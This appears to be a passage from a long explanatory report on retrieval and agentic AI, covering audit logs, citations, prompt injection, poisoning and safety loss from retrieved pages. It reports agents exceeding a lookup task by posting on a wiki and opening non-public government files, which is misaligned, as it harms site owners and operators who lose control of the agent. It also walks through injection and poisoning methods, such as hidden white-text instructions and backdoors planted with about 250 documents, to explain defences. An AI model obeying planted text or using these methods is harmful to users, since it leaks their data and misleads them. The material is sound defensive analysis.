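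It is often reasonable not to click on citations, because many answers don't matter enough to check. Checking every citation in a long report may also be impractical. In the test by Rao and colleagues, Google's deep-research system gave an average of 113 web addresses per question. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than nine hours.

### What a log shows an auditor

An auditor can also look at how an agent arrived at an answer. For example, the log of the agent that searched for the president of Peru would contain the first query, the old page that names Kuczynski, the second query with the current year, and the news report. An auditor could see that the agent had found an outdated page and searched again. The model's weights contain no such record, because answering a question doesn't change them.

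Browser Use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser, logs the model's output, the page address and the result of each action at every step. *AgentTell* (2026) used these logs to check whether an agent had written down a secret before it visited a test page. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines three open-source deep-research systems in which several agents share the work. Checking sentences from each agent separately let the researchers trace citation mistakes to the agent responsible.

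If a complete search log contains no lookup before an answer, the facts came from the model's weights or the user's own text. But a logged lookup doesn't prove that the model used the result, because it may still have answered from memory. An auditor who relies on search logs can also miss misuse. A user who asks for dangerous information already in the model's weights leaves no suspicious search in the log, although a record of the conversation would show the request.

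*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the model's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Software can save the reasoning a model writes out, but that text may not match what the model did. Khan and Bhuyan cite a finding that the written reasoning of two search agents did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers. The influence of a retrieved page is even harder to record. Abbas and colleagues found that once the passages were in the context window, they could no longer tell from the model's probabilities for its answer whether it came from memory.

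An auditor with access to the model can instead run it again on the saved pages with one fact changed. The log must then include the text of each page as the agent saw it, because web pages change and disappear.

Debugging logs may also omit what an auditor needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a record may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or which company rule allowed it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes recording each tool call's full content, output and time, along with any rule decision that allowed or blocked it. The log also needs protection against later changes, since an operator could otherwise delete embarrassing entries.

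### What logging costs in privacy

Search queries can together reveal private information even if no single query does. Suppose an agent reads a company's confidential plans, then searches for "Norvale Foods factory closures" and "unemployment in Dunmore". Anyone who sees both queries can guess which factory will close. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests for this by giving an observer only the agent's web queries and a list of questions about the private information.

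A log can reveal what a user asked even if it omits the queries. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes attacks that reconstruct a user's request from the sequence of websites an agent visits, and infer traits such as gender or political views from several sessions. An internet provider or search company may see some of this activity even without a log, but a log keeps it all in one place, often with passwords and private files. A log can also undermine revocation, because a saved copy of a page remains after an administrator deletes the original from the store.

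*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends restricting who can read a log and for what purpose, limiting how long it is kept, and extracting only the evidence that a dispute requires. Privacy conflicts with auditing because an auditor needs the complete pages to rerun an old answer, while the operator needs to delete them soon to protect the user's privacy.

### Is a flawed citation better than none?

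Even a flawed citation generally makes a claim easier to refute for a person who checks it. If an answer says that a bridge's cables were replaced but cites a page about repainting the bridge, a reader can discover the mismatch in a few minutes. Without the citation, the same reader would have to search for the bridge's whole repair history and might never be sure. Onweller and colleagues could measure the error rates they report only because the models named pages that a program could fetch.

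However, a failed citation doesn't refute the claim, since the engineers may still have replaced the cables. A citation that passes may point to a page that is wrong or that somebody planted. For a reader who doesn't check, a flawed citation may be worse than none. Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages can create a false sense of trust.

It would help if providers checked citations before showing an answer, since few users will. Checking for dead links is easy and works well. A program can also check whether each cited page supports its sentence, though these programs make mistakes too. If a sentence fails, it is honest to remove it or tell the reader that it has no source. Searching for another page that agrees with the sentence will raise the system's citation precision, but the new citation will have been added after the fact, which these checks can't detect.

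## What happens when retrieved text contains instructions or planted falsehoods?

A model sometimes follows instructions in a retrieved page, and it usually repeats the page's false statements. Since 2025, developers have made models much less likely to follow such instructions, though they haven't eliminated the problem, and most of their defences do nothing about false statements. Falsehoods can also enter through the training text, and nobody can reliably remove them from a trained model's weights, whereas an operator can find and delete a poisoned record in a retrieval store.

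### One stream of text

Database programmers once had a similar problem, because a user could type a command into a form and the database would run it. They largely solved it by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never executes the input. A language model, however, receives instructions and retrieved text as one stream of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow instructions in some parts than in others, but this is only a learned tendency. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

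A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be safe from injection but not very useful, because people ask agents to follow a recipe, install software according to its manual or fix the fault described in a customer's complaint. The model has to work out which instructions the user wants it to follow.

The following invented case is harmless, but a harmful one would take the same course:

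1. A user asks an agent to compare three campsites near a lake. The agent can search the web, fetch pages and edit the user's calendar.
2. The agent fetches the second campsite's page. The owner has hidden a sentence there, in white letters on a white background, asking AI assistants to add the campsite's open day to the reader's calendar.
3. The software extracts the text of the page and puts it into the context window. This strips out the colours, so the hidden sentence now looks like the rest of the page.
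4. The model generates its next step. It would normally fetch the third page, but the hidden sentence has made a calendar entry more probable, and this time the model writes a call to the calendar tool.
5. The software runs the call, which is valid and uses a tool the agent may use. The user gets a comparison of campsites and an appointment they never asked for.

The campsite owner needed no access to the user's computer or to the model. In a more serious example from Anthropic, an agent reads a supplier's email containing hidden instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies the user wanted. The damage from such instructions depends on what the agent's tools can access.

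An attacker can leave an instruction visible by rewriting part of a page so that the instruction fits the page's subject and reads like ordinary content. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier experiments in which researchers misdirected agents through forum posts, pop-ups and small changes to the pixels of an image.

### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In late 2025 it tested its Chrome extension, running Claude Opus 4.5, against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0 percent of the attacks that the model encountered succeeded. The extension's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 percent. New safeguards reduced it to 1.4 percent, which Anthropic still calls a meaningful risk.

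These attacks soon became too easy for newer models, so Anthropic hired professional attackers to find better ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports the results in 129 browsing scenarios with ten attempts at each. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 added newer models. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before they acted:

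| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78% | 4.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 9% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 7% | 0% |

The last three models had stronger safeguards than the first two. With these, Opus 4.8 also improved, from 0.5 to 0.08 percent.

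The true success rate could be above zero even though the measured rate was zero. If attacks could succeed in 2.3 percent of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. The attackers also developed their methods against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic cautions that these methods may miss weaknesses specific to other models. Anthropic's two documents give identical rates for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, which suggests that Opus 5 faced the same attacks. Attackers who studied Opus 5 directly might succeed more often.

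Newer models aren't always more resistant to injected instructions. In tests where the model operates a computer through its screen, 0.46 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7, 7.14 percent against Opus 4.8 and 0.54 percent against Opus 5. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 only to 5.11 percent. Upgrading an agent can therefore make it easier to attack for a while, even if the new model is better at its work.

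Comparisons between companies are harder. Anthropic reports results from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic chose to publish these numbers about its rivals, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, which should, if anything, have made them easier to attack.

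According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5, released in April, covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as email. OpenAI says its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How small rates add up

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

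$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.5 percent, the rate for Opus 4.8 with its original safeguards, 200 attempts give 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63 percent.

Published tests provide a way to check the assumption of independence. One is an older Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The predictions below come from the formula.

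| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, browsing, with safeguards | 0.5% | 10 | 5% | 3.9% |
| Opus 5, browsing, no safeguards | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 9% |
| Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

The formula overestimates the risk each time, and in three cases by a lot. The reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks on one scenario out of 40 succeed 20 percent of the time and attacks on the other 39 never do. The average is 0.5 percent per attempt, but even an attacker with unlimited attempts can break only one scenario. In general, if scenario *i* has its own probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and the average over *S* scenarios is *p̄*, then

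$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

with equality only if all the scenarios are equally easy, or if *n* is 1. The 63 percent for 200 attempts is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. It is still a fair warning, since 13 of the 40 coding scenarios failed at least once although 99.4 percent of single attempts did.

Whether attempts are independent matters less when many agents read the same page. If a million agents visit a page with planted instructions and each has a 0.5 percent chance of following them, the expected number of successes is 5,000, even if the visits aren't independent. A careful attacker would also test several wordings in private and publish the best one, which would succeed more often than the average wording.

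Defenders also have advantages outside testing. Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests could practise on the exact scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target system works and risks discovery with every failed attempt.

### What is already on the web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for common phrases from known attacks. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage as fitting the page's subject or out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

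Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners played pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone, and others asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. One site owner tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, probably to waste their resources.

A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the files on a user's machine, but they were crude and Google thought them unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the increase may be from a very small base. The scan also left out most social media and any attack without a familiar phrase, and it couldn't cover email or private documents.

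The security company Forcepoint searched the web separately and found the same injection templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, and the evidence so far suggests that attackers are experimenting. Google expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, since hijacked agents can now do more for an attacker and automation makes attacks cheaper.

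### Planting a falsehood in a store

An attacker can also plant a false statement for a model to repeat. If a campsite's page includes a false statement that the neighbouring site has closed, the agent may leave the neighbour out of its comparison. Because the page contains no instruction, a defence that looks for instructions won't detect the attack. The experiment by Jeripity Venkata showed that commercial models usually accept such statements.

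With RAG, the attacker also has to make sure that the search returns the false passage. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) did this by planting passages with two parts, one that closely resembles an expected question and one that makes the false answer sound plausible. In the formula of Lewis and colleagues, the first part raises *p*(*z* | *x*), the match between passage and question, and the second raises *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), the probability of the false answer given the question and the passage. Planting five such passages per question in stores with millions of texts produced the attacker's answer about 90 percent of the time. The size of the store gave little protection because the model receives only the few passages that match best, and the attacker can supply most of them.

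The attack changes only the answers to questions the attacker has anticipated. The attacker also has to get text into the store, which is easy if the store copies a public wiki and hard if one librarian approves every document.

Replacing outdated entries in a store is an easy way to correct a model that uses retrieved entries instead of the facts in its weights, but the same behavior makes it easy for an attacker to mislead the model by planting false entries. A model with few facts in its weights, such as an LMLM, is particularly vulnerable because it has little knowledge that could contradict a false entry.

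### Poisoning the training text

Knowledge in the weights has the same problem, because most training text also comes from the open web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added documents in which the trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish.

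About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those documents made up roughly 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. If the number needed stays constant, a larger training set does not make a model harder to poison. Many people had assumed that large models would be very hard to poison because an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text.

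Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody knows whether a similar number of documents could teach a far larger model something more harmful. A false fact may also be harder to plant than a trigger phrase, because it competes with true statements on the subject in the training text. Obscure subjects would be easier to poison, since the training text contains few true statements about them and a model seems to need only a few hundred repetitions to learn a fact.

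The two attacks compare as follows:

| | Poisoned store | Poisoned training text |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the experiments | Five passages for each question | About 250 documents for one trigger |
| Delay | None once the search index includes the text | Until the developer trains and releases a model |
| Reach | People who ask that question and use that store | Everyone who uses the model or a copy of it |
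| Detection | The false passage is in the store and in the log | The model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger |
| Clean-up | Delete the passage and its copies | Retrain, or try to unlearn the behaviour |

A retrieval store is easier to attack than model weights, but its operator can trace a wrong answer to the passage that caused it. When a customer reports a wrong answer, the operator can look up which passages the model had read, rerun the question leaving out one passage at a time, and delete the one responsible. This requires a log with the full text of every retrieved passage, since citations don't reliably show which one the model used.

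The developer of a backdoored model doesn't know which phrase to look for, and may not know that the backdoor exists. Even if the developer discovers it, unlearning may only suppress the behaviour. If the model is open-weight, anyone who has already downloaded it keeps the poisoned copy.

Deleting a poisoned passage may leave copies in an agent's memory or a backup, and it doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done, such as sending a message. When an agent searches the open web, the operator can't delete a poisoned page and can only block it. The same page can do damage when agents read it, and again if a developer later collects it for training.

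### Training models to resist

Few developers expect to eliminate prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't a problem one can solve and move on from. OpenAI called it a persistent threat in December 2025, after its own testers found a new class of attacks on its Atlas browser, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). OpenAI responded with a model trained against such attacks and with stronger safeguards around it.

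Anthropic similarly places injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. The fall from 31.5 to 3.7 percent between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, both without safeguards, suggests that a better-trained model can remove most of the risk from known attacks by itself.

A model that has learned to distrust instructions in documents may mistake harmless text for an attack and refuse, for example, to follow an installation manual that the user told it to follow. When used with safeguards for coding, Opus 4.8 was slightly less resistant to injection than Opus 4.7. Anthropic accepted this because it thought Opus 4.8 better balanced resistance against false alarms.

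Another approach is to mark outside text more clearly. Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. StruQ, a research method described by Zhang and colleagues in *BrowseSafe*, trains a model to receive instructions and data through separate channels. This comes close to the database programmers' solution, but the model still has to learn to keep the two apart, and it can make mistakes.

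### Detecting injections

A second program can check text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's probes examine the numbers inside the model as it processes a tool's results. In coding tests, they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56 to 0.18 percent. A stronger setting called auto mode adds a classifier that checks the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. In the campsite case, the probe might miss the hidden sentence, but the classifier could still detect that nobody had asked for a calendar entry.

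Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get through. But an attacker who knows about both layers would look for an action that both would accept, so their misses may well be related.

Because real attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99 percent of injections but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pages. Out of a million pages, it flags 99 real injections and about 10,000 harmless pages. If an agent stopped at every alarm, about 99 percent of its stops would be unnecessary. Security researchers who often read about prompt injection would be affected most.

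Zhang and colleagues tested attack detectors on realistic pages based on material that a commercial browser agent had encountered. They added harmless elements that resemble attacks, so a detector couldn't succeed by reacting to suspicious formatting. Detectors trained on short, simple attacks did poorly. Models that reason at length may do better, but they are slow enough to annoy a user waiting for a page.

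Results on a fixed list of attacks can badly overstate how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Separating the reader from the actor

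Designers can also prevent the component that reads outside text from taking actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

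In the campsite example, the first model would write a program that fetches three pages, asks the second model for each site's price and distance from the lake, and shows the user a comparison. Only the second model would read the hidden sentence. Even if that model failed to recognise the attack and followed the instruction, the calendar would stay unchanged because the program has no step that edits it.

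CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard benchmark with this guarantee, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defence. The loss is modest, but it falls on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's latest email requests, nobody can write the full program before opening the email.

Microsoft's FIDES uses a related idea called information-flow control. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, carries the label over to anything derived from it, and refuses certain actions when untrusted data could influence them. Strict rules make the agent safer but block more legitimate work. For example, if a user wants to write to a campsite at the address on its website, a strict rule could block the message because the address is untrusted data.

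Neither design stops a planted falsehood. The second model can still return a false price, and the program will include it in the comparison.

### Choosing what the model reads

An operator can avoid many attacks by letting a model read only approved documents. This is the only one of these defences that works equally well against instructions and falsehoods, because it keeps both out. The drawback is narrower coverage. A collection that someone checks once a month won't include the news that a president resigned yesterday, and a small collection can't answer most of the questions people put to a web search.

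Private stores aren't automatically safe either. Anyone can add text to a mailbox by sending an email, and customers can add text to a company's support records by filing a complaint. An approved source may also contain mistakes that nobody planted.

When a question needs the open web, the system can check whether sources agree. For example, it can read ten passages separately, get an answer from each, and accept an answer only if more than half of the passages support it. An attacker then needs six false passages among the ten, and an instruction in one passage can't affect how the model reads the other nine. The method takes ten readings instead of one, and it fails if the attacker can publish six pages that appear to come from different people. It also rejects correct answers that appear in only one source, as is common with the obscure facts that people most need to look up.

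## Does access to outside sources make a model more willing to help with harm?

Retrieval can make models more willing to help with harmful requests they were trained to refuse, even when the sources are genuine and contain no prompt injection. The effect is large in many small open-weight models and mostly smaller in the commercial models researchers have tested. The danger is greatest when a page contains the harmful answer, but some models also become more willing to help after reading a page that argues against the request.

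### The same models with and without sources

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered from memory, then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent, and most of the other models also became clearly less safe.

Harmful paragraphs explain only part of this. For about 95 percent of the questions, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer, yet Llama-3-8B answered 7.9 percent of those questions unsafely. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a text about how police track vehicles into advice on evading police. Models also added harmful material from memory, although their instructions limited them to the documents.

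One model, Gemma-7B, seemed unaffected only because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22 percent of harmless questions even though it had received paragraphs containing the answers.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared five models without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. Four were open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion weights, and the fifth was GPT-4o mini. Two of the tests, BBQ and AIR-Bench, cover social bias. XSTest contains unsafe questions, and SafeArena contains harmful tasks for web agents, such as spreading misinformation. The table gives the share of requests refused, averaged over the five models, for one of the two web agents they built:

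| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90% | 70% | 63% | 76% |
| AIR-Bench | 75% | 53% | 52% | 58% |
| XSTest | 97% | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| SafeArena | 84% | 63% | 61% | 70% |

Most of the drop in refusals came with access to Wikipedia, and web access added little. In a further test, a single retrieved document caused most of the change. A safety prompt told the model to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. It restored between a quarter and a half of the lost refusals.

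Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm. Yu and colleagues also had a model score the safety of each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. With web access, the average score fell only from 4.91 to 4.58 on XSTest, but from 4.54 to 3.81 on SafeArena. The bias tests include questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and a model that looks up the employment figures and reports them isn't obviously less safe than one that refuses.

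Yu and colleagues also report that agents often behaved less safely than "uncensored" models, versions altered to remove their refusals. In the refusal rates from their main comparison, this holds only for the bias tests. On XSTest and SafeArena, the uncensored models refused less often than any of the agents. But in a separate test with Llama 3.2, an agent that used vector search on Wikipedia refused 68 percent of XSTest questions and 36 percent of SafeArena tasks, while the uncensored model refused 78 and 54 percent.

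Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. The smallest Gemma model, with one billion weights, refused 82 percent of SafeArena tasks without retrieval and 24 percent with Wikipedia. The 27-billion-weight version refused 91 percent without retrieval and 70 percent with it. The researchers stress that a gap between the two conditions remains, but it was less than half as large in the bigger model on all four tests.

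### Reading a page and fetching it

An agent both fetches a page and reads it, and either step could weaken its refusals. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated the effects of the two steps. They saved copies of 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests so that every model would see the same text. They tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

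| Condition | What the model receives | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| No page | Only the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Page in the prompt | The page's text and the request, with no tool | 2.47 |
| Fetch on request | A link and the request in one message | 2.66 |
| Fetch first | A harmless message asking it to fetch the page, then the request | 2.44 |

Reading the page accounts for most of the increase. Having the model fetch the page in response to the harmful request adds another 0.19 points, but this extra effect disappears when the two steps are separated. Nawal and colleagues call it commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page.

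Fetching first might also help because a second message gives the model another chance to refuse. To test this, the researchers put a harmless greeting before the usual combined request. The greeting produced only about a third of the reduction that fetching first did, so the separation itself seems to matter.

Fetching first didn't make the models less useful. It raised their average accuracy on ordinary trivia questions from 69 to 85 percent. But somebody has to choose the page before the model sees the request, which is possible when a user pastes a link or a company's assistant always reads the same manual. An agent that searches for itself can't fetch first, because it needs to know the request to write a query.

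### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal and colleagues also rated each page's stance, from opposing the request to directly fulfilling it. The most helpful pages raised the harm score to 2.91 when the model fetched them on request. Even opposing pages, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, raised it by 25 percent, from 1.80 to 2.25.

That percentage is the increase in the average score, not in the number of harmful answers. It also depends on the scale starting at 1, the score for a full refusal. If a full refusal counted as 0, the average would have risen from 0.80 to 1.25, an increase of 56 percent.

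The effect also varies a lot between models, and was statistically clear in five of the eight. The average score of the four Qwen2.5 models rose by 37 percent, compared with 12 percent for the other four. The overall average rise of 25 percent therefore partly reflects the large share of Qwen models in the sample, and may not hold for language models in general.

### Where the harmful content comes from

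When the researchers replaced the relevant pages with unrelated ones, the harm score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. The unrelated pages still dealt with illicit subjects, such as malware for cash machines, so a page has to be about the subject of the request to weaken refusals.

Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page activates knowledge of the subject stored in the model's weights, and that the model then writes the harmful details from that knowledge. They looked for evidence of this in two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 14 billion weights.

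The first measurement was the probability that an answer would begin with words typical of a refusal. For the larger model, it was 92 percent without a page and 30 percent with an opposing page. Replacing the page's words about the harmful subject with neutral ones, while keeping its warnings, raised the probability back to 81 percent. The measure is crude because the list of typical words includes "I", which can also begin a helpful answer. But the smaller model showed the same pattern, and the change is large enough that measurement error is an unlikely explanation.

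In cases where an opposing page had made the answer more harmful, the pages averaged about 2 when scored as if they were answers, while the models' answers averaged more than 4. The models had evidently added to what the pages contained. Most of these answers shared more words with what the same model wrote when its refusals were disabled than with the page. This word comparison used only 25 answers, so it is suggestive at best.

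An et al. and Yu et al. propose a different but compatible explanation. Safety training mostly uses questions without documents, whereas a retrieval system gives the model sources to summarise. The model may then treat the request as a summarising task and give less weight to whether it should answer.

The results with unrelated pages contradict Yu and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe. Their agents searched for pages about each request, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the effect of relevant text from the effect of having any text at all.

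### A partial replication

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 346 harmful questions. They supplied Wikipedia articles that contained the answer, covered the same topic without the answer, or had nothing to do with the question. They checked whether the answers were correct as well as whether they were harmful. The table gives the share of harmful questions answered correctly:

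| Model | No articles | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave the most harmful answers when an article contained the requested information. When the articles covered the same topic but lacked that information, three models were about as safe as with no articles, or safer, while Phi was slightly less safe and Qwen was clearly less safe. Unrelated articles produced the safest results, partly because the models responded that the articles didn't contain the answer. A model that declines for this reason may still comply once it retrieves an article that does.

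Qwen's results also show that a more willing model isn't necessarily more informative. Judges rated Qwen's answers as more harmful when it had articles on the same topic, but the share of correct answers rose by less than two percentage points.

### Models that lack the knowledge

If the harmful details come from the weights, a model that never learned them should have little to add to a safety warning. Nawal and colleagues provide some support for this. They identified which of 100 requests the 14-billion-weight Qwen model could fulfil when its refusals were disabled. When the model was given an opposing page, its answers to those requests averaged 4.15 on the harm scale, compared with 2.25 for the rest.

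The results for the 7-billion-weight model are less clear. An opposing page raised the harm score for 35 percent of the requests that this model couldn't fulfil from memory and for only 16 percent of those it could. The second group already scored high without a page, which left less room for an increase. Some of the increase in the first group may also come from the model being more willing to answer without knowing how, since the score measures compliance and a confident wrong answer can score high.

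None of these studies tested a model trained on data filtered to remove hazardous text. Such a model would probably be safer when given a page that only warns about a danger, but it could still use a page that explains how to cause the harm, as O'Brien and colleagues found with harmless biology questions. Its refusals would therefore matter most when it was connected to a hazardous database, so an operator would need to test them with that connection in place.

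### Larger and newer models

Commercial models have varied widely in these tests. In the experiment by An and colleagues, adding harmless paragraphs raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0.3 to 0.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 3.6 to 11.4 percent for GPT-4o.

Nawal and colleagues tested six commercial models with opposing pages. The harm score rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. These averages exclude requests for copyrighted text because the pages for those requests discussed copyright enforcement instead of the requested works. On those requests, the pages made four of the six models much less compliant. Fetching the page first helped five of the six models but made DeepSeek-V3 more compliant.

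In these experiments the researchers chose the page the model read, but a model that decides for itself whether to search may refuse a request before reading anything. When Nawal and colleagues let models decide whether to fetch anything for a harmful request, o4-mini did so 1.4 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27 percent and the smallest Qwen model 85 percent.

The newest commercial models in these comparisons date from 2025, so the results may not apply to current models. The scores also depend on other models' judgments. Nawal and colleagues checked their scores against human ratings and found good agreement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three judges that agreed only moderately with one another, although the overall trends were similar for each judge.

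### Filtering requests, pages and answers

A filter that checks only the pages fails to flag most of them. Nawal and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 19 percent of the opposing pages and 39 percent of the most helpful ones. Summarizing the pages removed only about a third of the increase in harm, since a good summary still covers the same subject.

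Checking the finished answers worked much better. It reduced the share of harmful answers from 46 to 5 percent when models fetched pages, and from 25 to 4 percent when they didn't. However, with fetched pages, the filter would also block 21 to 25 percent of acceptable answers.

Another option is a search tool that refuses some queries. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this with harmless but unanswerable questions. Two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer much more often when the tool refused and explained why. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. If they did the same with harmful requests, blocking the search would keep hazardous pages out of the context window, but the models could still use whatever their weights contain.

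The harmful requests were openly so, and Llama Guard flagged 97 percent of them when given the requests alone, so a provider could stop most of them before any search. When the requests were neutral ones to summarise the same pages, Llama Guard flagged none of them alone and only 35 percent when given each request together with its page.

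## When does looking something up become acting on the world?

Looking something up becomes an action as soon as the request leaves the operator's own computers, because it sends data to someone else's machine. A connection meant only for reading often allows some writing too. In 2026, OpenAI asked agents to find information, and they posted thousands of messages on a German wiki and opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The year's best-documented incidents took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They are weaker evidence about retrieval because researchers had given those agents hacking tasks.

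### What each kind of access lets a model change

The table orders five common kinds of access by how much they let a model change.

| Access | What can leak | What the model can alter | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed local store, read-only | Stored text, to whoever sees the answers | Nothing | No changes to undo |
| Saved copy of the web | The same, if the isolation holds | Nothing | No changes to undo |
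| Live page fetching | Search terms, page addresses, the time and origin of each request | Visitor logs, and any page that accepts text without a login | A site's owner can delete a post, but nobody can recall a request |
| Logged-in browsing | Everything the account can read | Everything the account can change | A calendar entry, but not a message that someone has read |
| Running code with a network connection | Everything on the machine and on any system it can reach | The same | Only what the owners of those systems find out about |

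This order doesn't always match the likely damage. An agent logged in to a company's payroll could do more harm than one running code on an otherwise empty machine. But running code gives a model the most freedom, because the model can write its own tools. A search tool accepts a query and returns results, whereas a program can send any kind of request to any computer it can reach over the network.

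To undo a change, somebody has to know that it happened and what was there before. An operator usually has backups and logs for its own data store. On someone else's website, only the owner can restore a page, and the owner may not know that an agent changed it.

### What a live request sends and changes

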